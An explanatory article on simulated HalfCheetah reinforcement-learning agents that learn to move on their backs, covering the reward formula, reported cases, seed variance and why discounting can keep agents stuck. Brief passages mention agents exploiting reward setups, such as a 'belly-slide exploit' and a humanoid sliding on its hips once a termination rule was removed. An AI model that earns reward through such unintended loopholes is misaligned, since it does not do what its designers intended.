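# HalfCheetah agents that move on their backs, and how gaits differ between random seeds

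## The HalfCheetah task, its reward and its possible postures

In reinforcement learning, researchers train agents to control HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot, and reward them for running forward as fast as they can. Some agents learn to travel on their backs instead, as one does in a well-known 2018 video, and they also earn reward.

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program improves by trial and error. At each time step the program, called the agent, receives a list of numbers describing its situation, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. The agent's *policy* is the learned function, usually a neural network, that turns observations into actions. An episode is one attempt from start to finish, and the *return* is the sum of its rewards. In a *training run*, an algorithm starts with an untrained policy and adjusts it over hundreds or thousands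 of episodes to increase the return.

### The body and the task

The robot is simulated in MuJoCo, which computes how jointed bodies move and collide. Most researchers use the robot through Gymnasium, a free library of standard test tasks that the Farama Foundation maintains as the successor to OpenAI's Gym. According to the Farama Foundation's documentation page *Half Cheetah*, the model goes back to P. Wawrzyński's paper "A Cat-Like Robot Real-Time Learning to Run".

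The body looks like a running animal in side view. It has a torso with a head rigidly attached at the front, one back leg and one front leg, and each leg has a thigh, a shin and a foot. In its overview of the MuJoCo tasks, the Farama Foundation lists HalfCheetah among the "2D runners" and describes it as a quadruped, though it has only one leg at each end. Officially, it has nine body parts and eight joints, including two paws. Motors drive six of those joints, so an action is six numbers between −1 and 1, one torque command for each thigh, shin and foot.

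The observation has 17 numbers. Eight are positions: the height of the body, its pitch angle (the rotation of the torso in the vertical plane) and the angles of the six leg joints. The other nine are the velocities of these eight, plus the forward speed. By default, the agent does not receive its horizontal position. According to the Foundation, leaving it out can encourage a policy that behaves the same anywhere along the track.

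MuJoCo simulates HalfCheetah in timesteps of 0.01 seconds and holds each action for five of them, so the agent chooses an action every 0.05 seconds. An episode runs for 1,000 of these actions, or 50 seconds. At the start, the simulator adds a random offset of up to 0.1 in either direction to every position, and normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every velocity. LAMOUR's *MuJoCo HalfCheetah Environment Documentation* gives the starting pitch angle as 0, and the offset changes it by at most 0.1 radians, or just under six degrees. Every episode therefore begins with the robot upright, and an agent that moves on its back must first have tipped itself over.

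The task has gone through six versions, v0 to v5, and published experiments use several of them. The 1,000-step limit dates from v1. Versions v2 and v4 changed the software that connects the task to MuJoCo, v3 let users alter the reward weights and the starting noise, and v5 requires a newer simulator and accepts custom body models. The older documentation page, Gym's *Half Cheetah*, covers v0 to v4 and describes the same robot, but many labels in its table of observations are wrong. For instance, it lists the angle of the front thigh as a velocity of the tip. The joint names are therefore a better guide to older code than the descriptions next to them.

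### The reward

The reward at each step is forward velocity minus a charge for effort:

reward = (x after − x before) / 0.05 − 0.1 × (a₁² + a₂² + … + a₆²)

Here x is the horizontal position in metres and a₁ to a₆ are the six torque commands. The first term is the speed in metres per second, with a weight of 1. The second is the control cost, with a weight of 0.1.

Gym's page for the older versions gives the same control cost weight of 0.1 and the same 0.05-second step. Its formula has the two positions in the wrong order, which would reward running backward, but the text beside it makes clear that forward running earns positive reward. In MO-Gymnasium, a sister library whose tasks return the parts of a reward separately, the Farama Foundation splits the HalfCheetah reward into only two numbers, one for running forward and one for control cost. Adding them with weights of 1.0 and 0.1 recovers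 the original v5 task.

Summing the formula over an episode makes it simpler still. Each step's end position is the next step's start position, so all the intermediate positions cancel:

return = 20 × (final x − starting x) − 0.1 × (sum of all squared torque commands)

Each metre of net progress is worth 20 points, however the robot covers it. The six commands are each at most 1 in size, so their squares sum to at most 6, which limits the control cost to 0.6 per step, or 600 per episode. An agent that picks its torques uniformly at random has a control cost of about 0.2 per step. The Farama Foundation registers HalfCheetah-v5 with a reward threshold of 4,800, the return that marks the task as solved. An agent has to cover at least 240 metres to reach it.

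A published policy shows the two terms at work. Lonelyguyse1, in *SAC HalfCheetah-v5*, a model page on the sharing site Hugging Face, released a policy trained for 300,000 steps with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that pursues reward while keeping its actions partly random. The page reports one test episode:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Mean forward speed | 7.465 m/s |
| Mean reward per step | 7.032 |
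| Return | 7,031.927 |
| Final x position | 373.190 m |
| Largest tilt of the torso, either way | 0.269 rad |

The gap between speed and reward, 7.465 − 7.032 or about 0.43 per step, should be the control cost. Dividing by 0.1 gives a sum of squared commands of about 4.3 out of a possible 6, which corresponds to a typical command of about 0.85 on each joint. The policy is pushing its motors fairly close to their limits, yet the control cost cancels only about 6% of the speed reward. The distance travelled gives a consistent result. At 20 points per metre, 373.19 metres is worth about 7,464 points, and subtracting the return leaves a control cost of roughly 432 over the whole episode.

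This arithmetic assumes that the reward in this episode was not reduced by the guard Lonelyguyse1 added for training and testing, which penalises extreme torso angles and low torso heights. If the guard did reduce the reward, the true control cost was below 0.43. The page does not give the guard's thresholds, but a penalty seems unlikely because the robot never tilted more than about 15 degrees and, according to the page, did not fall.

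### No term for posture, and no penalty for falling

Neither term of the reward formula includes the torso's height or pitch angle. An upright agent and an upside-down agent that cover the same distance with the same torque commands therefore receive the same return. Posture can affect the score only indirectly, through the speeds that each pose makes possible and the effort those speeds require.

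A designer can also discourage falling without changing the reward formula, by ending the episode when the robot falls. This *early termination* deprives the agent of every reward it could still have earned. HalfCheetah has no such rule. The Farama Foundation states that the robot "never terminates", so an episode ends only after 1,000 steps. An agent that topples two seconds into an episode has 48 more seconds to earn reward from wherever it landed.

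Two closely related tasks, Hopper and Walker2d, differ in requiring the robot to stay within a range of states that the Farama Foundation's documentation calls healthy. Hopper has one leg and Walker2d has two, and both are confined to a vertical plane like HalfCheetah. By default, a Hopper episode ends as soon as the robot leaves the healthy range. The conditions include limits on the body's height and angle, and the documentation explains that a height out of bounds usually means the hopper has fallen. In *Source code for mushroom_rl.environments.mujoco_envs.hopper*, the MushroomRL library's version of the task, the default limits are a height above 0.7 and an angle within 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) of upright.

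Walker2d permits a wider range of angles. The Farama Foundation sets the torso's permitted height at 0.8 to 2 and its permitted angle at −1 to 1 radian, about 57 degrees each way. Walker2d also gives a bonus of 1 for every step in a healthy state. A half turn is 3.14 radians, so under the default settings neither robot could get onto its back without ending the episode. HalfCheetah can, and it loses reward only through the time and torque that the flip takes.

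### Why "on its back" and "facing backward" are the same pose

The simulator connects the HalfCheetah torso to the world through three joints. Two are slides, which let the body move forward or backward and up or down. The third is a hinge, which lets it pitch nose down or nose up. The hinge has no angle limit, so the robot can turn a full somersault. It cannot move sideways, turn left or right, or roll onto its side.

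This leaves only one way to get upside down. Take any point on the body that lies a distance *a* ahead of the centre of the torso and *b* above it. If the torso pitches nose-down by an angle θ, the point moves to

a cos θ + b sin θ ahead of the centre, and b cos θ − a sin θ above it.

At half a turn, cos θ is −1 and sin θ is 0, so the point ends up at −a and −b. The head is now behind instead of in front, and the legs are attached above instead of below. No value of θ reverses only one sign for the whole body. A real cat could roll onto its back with its head still pointing the way it was going, or turn sideways on its feet to face the other way, but HalfCheetah cannot roll or turn sideways.

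In an *inverted gait*, a repeated movement that carries the body forward while it lies on its back, the hindquarters lead and the head trails. A report that a HalfCheetah agent was "on its back" and another that it was "facing backward" may well describe the same thing.

Moving backward while upright is a different behaviour from moving on the back. The robot's pitch angle stays near 0 and its head still points forward, but its forward velocity is negative. At 2 metres per second, it loses 2 points per step before the control cost, or about 2,000 over an episode.

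| Pose | Head points | Travel in the rewarded direction | Travel in the other direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright, pitch near 0 | Forward | Running, positive reward | Backing up, negative reward |
| On its back, pitch near half a turn | Backward | Inverted gait, positive reward | Inverted but losing ground, negative reward |

(Positive here assumes that the robot moves fast enough to cover its control cost, which at 0.6 metres per second it always does.)

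### How the pitch angle is counted

The angle that the policy receives appears not to reset after a full turn. The policy may therefore be able to distinguish whether the robot has somersaulted once, twice or not at all, which a person cannot tell from a still frame.

The Farama Foundation describes the observation as MuJoCo's lists of positions and velocities, flattened and joined end to end. The source code for a HalfCheetah variant in garage, another reinforcement-learning library, does this. It copies the raw position list except for the first entry and leaves the angles unchanged. For a hinge, MuJoCo stores a running total of the rotation. DeepMind's *MjHingeJoint.cs*, a file from the plug-in that connects MuJoCo to the Unity game engine, labels the stored value as the joint angle "without normalization", and a later line divides it by a full turn and keeps the remainder to get an angle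 fit for display.

After one complete nose-down somersault the robot is upright again, but its pitch is about 6.28 instead of 0. When it lies on its back, its pitch is about 3.14 if it got there nose first and −3.14 if it went over backward. The two values in each pair describe the same physical orientation, but a neural network receives them as different inputs. A policy trained mostly on values near 0 may therefore not act sensibly when the robot lands on its feet at 6.28.

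The same detail matters when detecting inverted gaits from logged data. A threshold on the pitch angle would count a robot as upside down if it had somersaulted once and was now running normally. The cosine of the angle avoids this problem because it is close to 1 when the robot is upright and close to −1 when it is on its back, regardless of how many times it has turned over.

### Seeds, exploration and gaits

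Training uses random numbers at many points, and software generates them from a starting number, the *random seed*. The seed determines the initial weights of the policy network, the noise in the agent's actions and the small offsets in the starting pose. Two training runs with the same code, settings and task but different seeds therefore get different random numbers from the first step on. *Seed variance* is the spread of results between such runs. A seed can also be used in testing, where it has much less effect. Lonelyguyse1 trained the SAC policy with seed 7 and tested it with seed 8, without random variation in the actions, so the second seed could affect little besides the starting state.

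Much of the randomness in training serves *exploration*, which means trying actions other than those the current policy prefers in order to find better ones. An untrained HalfCheetah agent tries out torques, and the algorithm makes the ones that happen to move it forward more likely. Since falling does not end the episode, some of this early trial and error can happen when the robot is already on its back.

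A *gait mode* is one of several qualitatively different ways of moving that training can settle on, such as upright running or an inverted gait. The return is not enough to identify which one an agent has learned, because it depends only on distance and torque. Two runs with nearly equal returns may move quite differently, and a large difference in return may only mean that one upright runner is faster than another. Identifying the gait requires a video or a record of the pitch angle.

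A *local optimum* is a policy that no small change improves, although a better policy exists. Training algorithms mostly make small changes, so a run that reaches such a policy can stay there. A particular inverted gait is a local optimum only if no small change to the policy would increase the return, and watching the robot slide along on its back is not enough to establish this.

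## Reports of HalfCheetah agents moving on their backs

The best-known report of an inverted gait is a video in Alex Irpan's *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (2018), a blog post about how reinforcement learning fails in practice. Other researchers have also described HalfCheetah agents that turn upside down, and some have described different odd gaits that sound similar.

### Irpan's video

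The agent in the video learned with Normalized Advantage Functions (NAF). NAF trains a neural network to estimate how much reward will follow from each action in a given situation. It restricts that estimate to a simple curve with a single peak, so the agent can compute the best action directly instead of searching for it.

Irpan names the algorithm and the task but gives few other details of the run. He notes that the agent was getting some positive reward, which implies net progress in the right direction. He adds that the behaviour "definitely isn't what I wanted the robot to do", which suggests that the run was his own. He then gives his best guess, step by step, at how the agent came to flip over. He treats the case as a local optimum, not as reward hacking.

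Irpan does not give the seed, the return, the version of the task or the length of training. He also doesn't say how many agents he trained, how many ended up on their backs, or whether any agent with the same settings learned to run on its feet, so the video could show a typical result or the oddest of many. The reward is also slightly uncertain, because he describes it only as the robot's velocity and may have left out the control cost for brevity or trained without it.

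A software bug could also have produced the gait. Elsewhere in the post, Irpan says that one of his first projects at Google Brain was to implement NAF from the published paper, and that it took six weeks instead of the expected two or three because of several bugs. He does not say whether the video comes from that code, or whether he recorded it before fixing the bugs. If a bug did produce the gait, the robot still moved that way in the simulator, but the video would be weaker evidence of what a correct version of NAF tends to learn.

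In a June 2018 note, Irpan asked readers who use an example from the post to cite the paper it came from. He does not credit a paper for this video, so the post appears to be its original source.

### Irpan's other examples of chance

The same post gives three examples in which chance determined the result of training. None involves an inverted gait, but they show why Irpan regarded luck as a serious problem.

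In the Reacher task, the agent controls a two-segment arm attached to a central point and has to bring the tip to a target. In one failed run, the network's random initial weights tended to produce very large positive or negative outputs, so most actions pushed the joints as hard as possible and the arm began to spin at high speed. To stop the spin, the agent needed to take several exploratory actions that worked against it, and in this run it never did. Irpan traces this failure to the random initial weights, while his guess about HalfCheetah starts from random exploration in general. He does not say how many other Reacher agents he trained or how they fared.

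The Pendulum task is even simpler. The agent applies a single torque to a pendulum and has to balance it upright, and the reward increases as the pendulum gets closer to vertical. After fixing his bugs, Irpan trained ten agents with identical settings and different seeds. Seven learned the task and three did not. Ten runs are too few to estimate the failure rate precisely, because a standard 95% confidence interval for three failures in ten is about 7% to 65%. Still, this is a proper seed experiment because it includes the number of runs and a result for each, which the HalfCheetah video does not.

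The last example uses HalfCheetah itself. Irpan reproduces a plot from "Variational Information Maximizing Exploration", a 2016 paper by Rein Houthooft and colleagues that proposes a way to make agents explore more. The researchers used trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy, and made the reward sparser. An agent receives a sparse reward only when it reaches a goal, whereas the standard HalfCheetah task rewards all forward movement.

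The plot shows the median return over ten seeds, with a shaded band from the 25th to the 75th percentile. The lower edge of the band is very close to zero. Irpan concludes that about a quarter of the runs, which would be two or three of the ten, were failing because of the seed alone. A return near zero means that the agent rarely or never reached the reward, but it does not show the robot's posture. A robot that slid far enough on its back would presumably have earned the reward. The plot is therefore evidence that the seed can determine whether a HalfCheetah agent learns anything under a sparse reward, but not that it determines whether the agent runs or lies down.

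### Other agents that turned upside down

The clearest independent report is in *Parameter Space Noise for Exploration*, which Matthias Plappert and colleagues first posted in June 2017. They last revised the paper on 31 January 2018, two weeks before Irpan published his post, so their observation does not come from his.

Plappert and colleagues trained HalfCheetah agents with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which trains one network to choose actions and another to estimate how good those actions are. The first network always gives the same action in the same situation, so researchers usually add random noise to make the agent explore. The usual choice is *action noise*, which adds a random amount to each torque command. Plappert and colleagues proposed *parameter noise*, which instead adds random amounts to the first network's weights.

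HalfCheetah agents trained without noise or with action noise learned to flip onto their backs and "wiggle" forward. Agents with parameter noise began similarly but later stopped moving this way. This is stronger evidence than a single video because it describes the usual outcome of whole training conditions. However, Plappert and colleagues describe the result only in words and do not state the task version or the number of seeds, so a reader cannot tell how many agents were on their backs in each condition.

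*Better exploration with parameter noise* (2017), an OpenAI blog post about the same work, reports that after 20 episodes on HalfCheetah, a policy trained with parameter noise scored around 3,000 and one trained with action noise scored around 1,500. Under the standard reward, a return of 1,500 corresponds to 75 to 105 metres, depending on the control cost, or about 1.5 to 2.1 metres per second. A return of 3,000 corresponds to 150 to 180 metres. The difference appeared early in training, since 20 full episodes are less than 17 minutes of simulated time.

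OpenAI does not state the posture of either policy, so 1,500 is not necessarily the score of an agent wiggling on its back. An upright agent that runs slowly could score the same. The text of the post mentions only "higher scores and more elegant behaviors" with parameter noise.

A robot can also turn over without a learned policy. Guzman, Oliveira and Ramos (2020), in *Heteroscedastic Bayesian Optimisation for Stochastic Model Predictive Control*, controlled HalfCheetah with a planner called model predictive path integral control (MPPI). At every step, MPPI generates random variations on its current plan and uses a model of the robot to simulate the outcome of each. It combines the variations into a new plan, giving more weight to those with better outcomes, and carries out the first action. The planner used ten variations and looked 14 steps ahead, which is 0.7 seconds at the standard step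 length.

They report that the robot "would tend to turn upside down as its speed increases", and they changed the reward for that reason. MPPI does not build up a policy over many episodes, so a habit from early training cannot explain why this robot turned over. It may have done so because its body is hard to keep level at speed, or because the planner simulated only 0.7 seconds ahead.

Guzman and colleagues do not report how many times the robot flipped, what score the upside-down posture received, or what it did after it turned over. The robot may have kept moving on its back, as in Irpan's video, or got stuck there.

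*GEP-PG* (2018), which describes a method that explores first and then trains a DDPG agent on what it has found, makes a similar remark about speed. It reports that a cheetah that runs too fast may fall, and its nearly optimal performance then drops suddenly. These falls are accidents that reduce the agent's reward, whereas the wiggling agents had learned to earn reward on their backs. Both behaviors may begin with a body that tips over easily.

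### Gaits on the head, knee or belly

Some reports describe agents that move on neither their feet nor their backs. *Mujoco Demo*, an online benchmark report from Weights & Biases, describes an agent that reached a return of around 1,700 by walking on its head. It learned with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that keeps each change to the policy small. Under the standard reward, a return of 1,700 corresponds to between 85 and 115 metres, compared with the 373 metres covered by the upright agent that Lonelyguyse1 trained with SAC.

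The benchmark also includes DDPG and TD3, a later refinement of DDPG, and TD3 achieved the highest returns. The paper attributes PPO's poor result to the head-walking. That is plausible, but confirming it would require an upright PPO agent with a higher return, because PPO might also have scored poorly when running upright.

Pinneri, Sawant and colleagues (2020), in *Sample-efficient Cross-Entropy Method for Real-time Planning*, describe a rolling motion as "commonly found by strong optimization schemes". Their planner tries many action sequences, keeps the best and generates new ones close to them. They penalised large torso angles to prevent rolling. A rolling robot keeps turning, but it is upside down once in every turn, so a still frame could make it look like one that travels on its back. Few of these reports indicate how common a motion is. This one does so only for rolling, and without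 a count.

The usual gait can also depend on the simulator. According to *Hierarchical Empowerment* (2023), the half-cheetah's default forward gait in Brax, another physics simulator, differs noticeably from its typical gait in MuJoCo. In Brax, the robot pushes itself forward with its back knee instead of its feet. The researchers made this worse in their own version by increasing the number of physics steps per action. Reports are therefore hard to compare unless they name the simulator and its settings.

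Lonelyguyse1's model page describes an added "anti-flip" guard that ends the episode after a clear fall or a "belly-slide exploit". Someone who writes such a rule has probably seen these postures or read about them, but the page does not report an agent that used them. A belly-slide also differs from an inverted gait because the torso is low but the right way up.

Simulated agents other than HalfCheetah have also learned to slide. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) includes an anecdote about a humanoid that learned to slide on its hips after researchers removed the rule that ended an episode when its body dropped too low.

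### An agent that moved backward

In January 2023, a GitHub user reported a HalfCheetah policy that tended to move backward, a failure that is easy to confuse with an inverted gait (hdelecki, 2023, *Unexpected policy behavior in halfcheetah ARS example*). The user had run an example that came with the physics simulator Dojo. It used augmented random search (ARS), which tries small random changes to a policy and moves it toward those that score better. The user expected behaviour like that in Dojo's documentation, but the mean reward was around −23.

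Unlike an agent with an inverted gait, this one had failed to learn the task, since it lost reward by travelling in the wrong direction. If the example used the standard formula, −23 points would mean the robot moved little more than a metre backwards in an episode. hdelecki does not mention its posture.

Someone on the project replied that the latest version of Dojo no longer included the example. They gave no definite cause but pointed to many changes in the simulation and in how it handles contact with the ground. Training was probably sensitive to those settings and to the reward function, so the changes, rather than an unlucky seed, could have broken the example.

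The table sets the main reports side by side. A dash means that no version or score accompanies the behaviour.

| Report | Method | Simulator or task version | Behaviour | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irpan | NAF | HalfCheetah, version – | Moves forward on its back | – |
| *Parameter Space Noise for Exploration* | DDPG, no noise or action noise | Gym, version – | Flips onto its back and wiggles forward | – |
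| Guzman and colleagues | MPPI planner | Gym, version – | Turns upside down as speed increases | – |
| Pinneri and colleagues | Planners | Gym v3 | Rolls | – |
| Weights & Biases | PPO | HalfCheetah-v2 | Walks on its head | About 1,700 |
| *Hierarchical Empowerment* | Default gait | Brax | Pushes off its back knee | – |
| hdelecki | ARS | Dojo | Moves backward | About −23 |

### Frequency and cause

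One genuine video is enough to show that a behaviour occurs. Irpan's video shows the inverted gait, and Plappert and colleagues, who used a different algorithm, separately reported it. A fault in one person's code is therefore unlikely to explain both reports.

Estimating how often HalfCheetah agents move on their backs would take a count of all the agents trained, including the unremarkable ones. People share videos of a robot on its back because they are funny, as Irpan says of his own, and have little reason to write about agents that run normally. This makes the gait look more common than it is. Other cases can go unreported because benchmark papers usually plot average returns, and an agent on its back can go unnoticed unless someone watches it.

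Small experiments can easily miss the gait. If one agent in ten ended up on its back, an experiment with five seeds would have a 59% chance of containing no such agent, and an experiment with ten seeds would have a 35% chance.

The cause is even harder to determine from a finished policy. An agent may have flipped by chance early in training and stayed on its back, or it may have learned to run first and then toppled as it gained speed. Both could look the same in a video recorded at the end. To tell them apart, a researcher would need recordings or pitch angles from throughout training, and preferably a second set of runs with one thing changed. The comparison in *Parameter Space Noise for Exploration* comes closest to this, because the groups used different kinds of noise and ended with different gaits.

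## Why an inverted gait can earn reward and be hard to leave

An agent on its back earns as much per metre as an upright one, so once it is there it can gain by learning to move that way. This does not explain how it got there, or why it stays when running on its feet would pay more. Irpan offers an explanation in five steps, which he calls his "best guess":

1. During random exploration, the agent finds that falling forward earns more than standing still.
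2. It falls forward so often that this becomes a habit.
3. It then finds that one strong push adds a backflip, which earns a little more.
4. The backflip becomes a habit too.
5. From then on, learning to move forward on its back is easier than learning to get up and run.

Irpan worked backward from the finished gait and reports no measurements from earlier in the run. The first four steps follow fairly directly from how reinforcement learning works. The fifth depends on how hard it is for HalfCheetah to get up, which is much less certain.

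### How falling becomes a habit

Many algorithms improve a policy by *policy gradient*. After collecting some episodes, they change the network's weights in proportion to

the average, over all recorded steps, of (the change that makes the chosen action more likely) × (the advantage of that action)

The *advantage* is how much more reward followed the action than the agent usually earns from the same situation. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A movement that the agent never tried contributes nothing to the average, however much reward it would have earned.

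The current policy determines what data the agent collects, and the agent learns its next policy from that data. Irpan warns that an agent that explores too much collects junk and learns nothing, while one that explores too little settles into poor behavior.

An agent can easily discover early in training that falling forward earns reward. A robot that stands still with its motors off earns nothing, and one that twitches at random loses about 0.2 points per step to the control penalty. A forward topple that carries the torso half a metre earns 10 points. *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2016) described the same trap two years before Irpan's post. For its six locomotion tasks, which include HalfCheetah, the paper lists "staying at the origin or diving forward slowly" among the apparent local optima early in training, and attributes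 them to the penalties for effort and for falling over. The standard HalfCheetah task does not penalise falling, so diving forward should be at least as attractive there.

The third step needs only a short burst of torque. *Heavy-tailed* exploration makes such bursts more likely because it draws very large actions far more often than the usual bell curve does. *On the Sample Complexity and Metastability of Heavy-tailed Policy Search in Continuous Control* (2021) tested this on a HalfCheetah task in another simulator, Roboschool, with a bonus of 2 for every step above a set speed. The agents improved faster than agents with ordinary noise, which the paper attributes to larger jumps between states. This supports the idea that a rare, extreme action can take an agent somewhere new, but the result compares returns, so it does not show whether any of those jumps were flips.

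Irpan's wording also leaves it unclear which way the robot turned over. Falling forward turns it nose down and a backflip turns it nose up, so, read literally, the agent reversed its direction of rotation between the second step and the third. He may have used "backflip" for any half turn. A log of the pitch angle would resolve this, since the sign of the angle depends on the direction of rotation.

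Once the agent habitually flips over, it learns mostly from time spent on its back. If it flips within one second, 98% of the steps in each episode come from that posture. *Multi-expert learning of adaptive legged locomotion* (2020) guards against this problem in legged robots by ending an episode when the robot can no longer recover, so that irreversible failures do not skew the data. *Accessibility-Based Clustering for Efficient Learning of Locomotion Skills* (2021) names two obstacles to learning to get up after a fall: the reward can be sparse, delayed or deceptive, and the agent can keep revisiting the same few states.

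### What a store of old experience can preserve

*On-policy* algorithms, such as TRPO and PPO, learn from episodes the current policy has just produced, then discard them. If every new episode includes a flip, upright running soon disappears from the training data.

*Off-policy* algorithms, such as DDPG and SAC, can also learn from older experience. They store past steps in a large *replay buffer* and train on random samples from it. The DDPG agents in *GEP-PG* kept the latest million steps, or 1,000 full episodes. After every 100 steps in the simulator, they trained on 50 batches of 64 stored steps, so they drew each stored step about 32 times on average before it dropped out of the buffer. One lucky recovery could therefore influence many updates, whereas an on-policy algorithm would use it briefly and then discard it.

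A replay buffer lets an agent learn from old running only if the agent learned to run before it flipped. An agent that followed Irpan's five steps has never run, so its early experience consists of standing, twitching and falling. The agent in Irpan's video probably had a replay buffer, since its algorithm, NAF, normally uses one, but the buffer would not have helped much if it contained no running.

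*GEP-PG* fills the buffer in advance with varied movements from a separate exploration stage. According to the paper, on-policy algorithms cannot use this remedy because they have no such buffer.

### When getting up would pay

An agent on its back gives up some reward now if it gets up, but earns more later by running. Most algorithms weigh the two with a *discount factor* γ, which reduces a reward *t* steps ahead to γᵗ of its full value. A steady reward of *r* per step is then worth r / (1 − γ) in total.

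Suppose the discount factor is 0.99, the value the DDPG agents in *GEP-PG* used. Suppose also, with made-up numbers, that the robot earns 2 points per step on its back and 5 per step running upright, and that it needs *k* steps without reward to get up. Over a full episode, the two gaits would earn 2,000 and 5,000 points, and the second total is slightly above the official threshold of 4,800.

value of staying down = 2 / (1 − 0.99) = 200

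value of getting up = 0.99ᵏ × 5 / (1 − 0.99) = 0.99ᵏ × 500

Getting up earns a higher return than staying down as long as 0.99ᵏ is greater than 2/5. This is true when *k*, the number of steps needed to get up, is below about 91, or a little over 4.5 seconds. If the robot needs 50 steps, or 2.5 seconds, getting up returns about 303 and staying down returns 200.

HalfCheetah can turn over quickly. In *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* (2020), agents that sought out new behaviours learned to do triple backflips in trajectories of 100 steps. That is 5 seconds, or an average of less than a second per half turn. However, those robots could start by pushing off the ground with their feet, which a robot on its back cannot do.

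*Robust Recovery Controller for a Quadrupedal Robot using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a controller that got ANYmal, a physical four-legged robot, upright within 5 seconds from all 50 fallen poses in one test. Five seconds is 100 HalfCheetah steps, just beyond the break-even point. The comparison is rough because 5 seconds is an upper limit on the recovery time and ANYmal's body is very different from HalfCheetah's.

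Some researchers treat being upside down as unrecoverable. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) labels the state irreversible once HalfCheetah has tipped more than 120 degrees, even though its version of the robot has five times the usual torque. This label is a design choice and does not show that the robot cannot get up. *SafeExplorer* (2026) trains a separate recovery policy for HalfCheetah but ends the episode when the pitch passes 1.57 radians (90 degrees). The recovery policy prevents falls, so it cannot provide a value for *k* either.

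The discount factor can reverse the verdict. The table keeps the same speeds and the same 50-step recovery:

| Discount factor | Longest recovery that pays | Value of staying down | Value of getting up in 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8 steps (0.4 s) | 20 | 0.3 |
| 0.95 | 17 steps (0.9 s) | 40 | 8 |
| 0.98 | 45 steps (2.3 s) | 100 | 91 |
| 0.99 | 91 steps (4.6 s) | 200 | 303 |
| 0.995 | 182 steps (9.1 s) | 400 | 778 |

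With a discount of 0.98 or below, an agent that maximised its objective perfectly would stay on its back. The best choice also depends on how fast each gait is. With a discount of 0.99, a robot that earns 4 points per step on its back should get up only if it can do so within 22 steps.

Researchers usually report the undiscounted return, which favours getting up more strongly. If getting up takes 50 steps, it increases this return whenever at least 84 steps of the episode remain. An agent with a short horizon can therefore earn more discounted return, the measure it learns from, by staying on its back, even when getting up would increase the return that researchers report.

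In the HalfCheetah log of *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026), an automated search over training settings got better returns with a discount of 0.99 than with 0.98, 0.985 or 0.995, though it did not isolate the discount's effect on posture. If a longer horizon helped only by making recovery worthwhile, 0.995 should have done at least as well as 0.99. A longer horizon also makes future reward harder to estimate, which may explain why 0.995 did worse. Many failed settings scored about 1,700 to 1,900, close to the 2 points per step in the example, but these scores do not show the robot's posture.

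### Why the agent may never find out

The value of 303 depends on the robot running well as soon as it is up. An agent that has never learned to run may get up by luck, follow its habit and flip over again. It is then back where it started after 50 steps without reward, so the attempt was worth about 0.99⁵⁰ × 200, or 121. Because staying down was worth 200, the learning rule can make recovery less likely even after the robot succeeds in getting up.

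Failed attempts to get up also teach the agent to stay on its back. If the robot tries for 5 steps and then goes back to sliding, the value falls from 200 to 190. If it stops after 49 steps, one short of success, the value falls to 122. The longer a failed attempt lasts, the more the value falls, and the reward for getting up comes only once the robot is running upright, so an algorithm that makes small improvements gets no signal that it is approaching a better gait.

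Recovery may not be worth attempting even when it sometimes works. Suppose the agent does know how to run, each recovery attempt takes 50 steps, and a failure leaves it on its back. With the values above, trying is worthwhile only if it succeeds more than about 44% of the time, so an agent that succeeds in one attempt out of five would do better, for now, to stop trying.

Irpan's fifth step leaves out another way to escape. Every episode starts with the robot upright, so the agent could stop flipping and learn to run from the start instead of learning to get up. This seems easier, but a slow upright gait is worth less than the flip. Shuffling forward upright at 1 point per step has a value of 100, while flipping and sliding is worth close to 200. The algorithm therefore favours the flip until the upright gait earns more than about 2 points per step. The agent also gets little practice at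 running if it spends only the first second of each episode on its feet.

This pattern fits Irpan's broader theory that reinforcement learning is very sensitive to its starting point because the agent collects its own data and its only feedback is a single number. He suggests that an agent improves quickly if it finds good examples early by chance, and otherwise becomes more and more confident that anything new will fail.

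This argument explains how an agent could get stuck in an inverted gait even though it would earn more by running, which is what Irpan's fifth step requires. It doesn't prove that the gait is a local optimum in the strict sense, because a network has thousands of weights, and some small change to them might make the robot both slide faster and tip toward its feet.

### Why random noise seldom gets the robot up

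An agent could still discover the whole movement by chance. How likely this is depends on how the noise behaves over time.

Suppose the algorithm adds independent noise to each torque command at every step, with a standard deviation of σ. A strong push in one step will probably be followed by a weak or opposite one, so the pushes largely cancel. Averaged over *n* steps, the noise has a standard deviation of only σ/√n. The chance that one joint gets an average push of at least σ in a chosen direction is then:

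| Length of push | Spread of the average push | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step (0.05 s) | σ | About 1 in 6 |
| 10 steps (0.5 s) | 0.32σ | About 1 in 1,300 |
| 50 steps (2.5 s) | 0.14σ | Less than 1 in a trillion |

A training run of one million steps contains 100,000 separate stretches of 10 steps, so a half-second push would occur about 80 times in each joint. A 2.5-second push would almost certainly never occur. This would explain why an agent finds a flip, which needs one short push, long before it finds a slow way back up.

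The calculation is only a rough guide. A robot may have many ways to get up, few of which need a steady push in one direction, and gravity might help once the body starts to roll. But the robot has six joints to coordinate, and after each random push the policy keeps outputting torques suited to sliding, which tend to bring the robot back to its usual gait.

Many DDPG agents, including some in *GEP-PG*, use Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise, which is correlated from step to step and so pushes a joint the same way for a while. *GEP-PG* gives the rate at which the noise returns to zero as 0.15. If the code applies that rate in full at every step, most of a push fades within about six steps, or 0.3 seconds. Such a short push helps with flips more than with a recovery lasting 2.5 seconds. A slower return to zero would make long pushes more common.

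Parameter noise is even more consistent, because the altered policy responds the same way each time it is in the same situation. OpenAI suggests that this consistency over time is why the method explores better. A random change to the weights still has to produce a useful movement, but when it does, the agent can carry out that movement from beginning to end. In Plappert and colleagues' experiments, agents with parameter noise eventually stopped wiggling on their backs, which fits this explanation.

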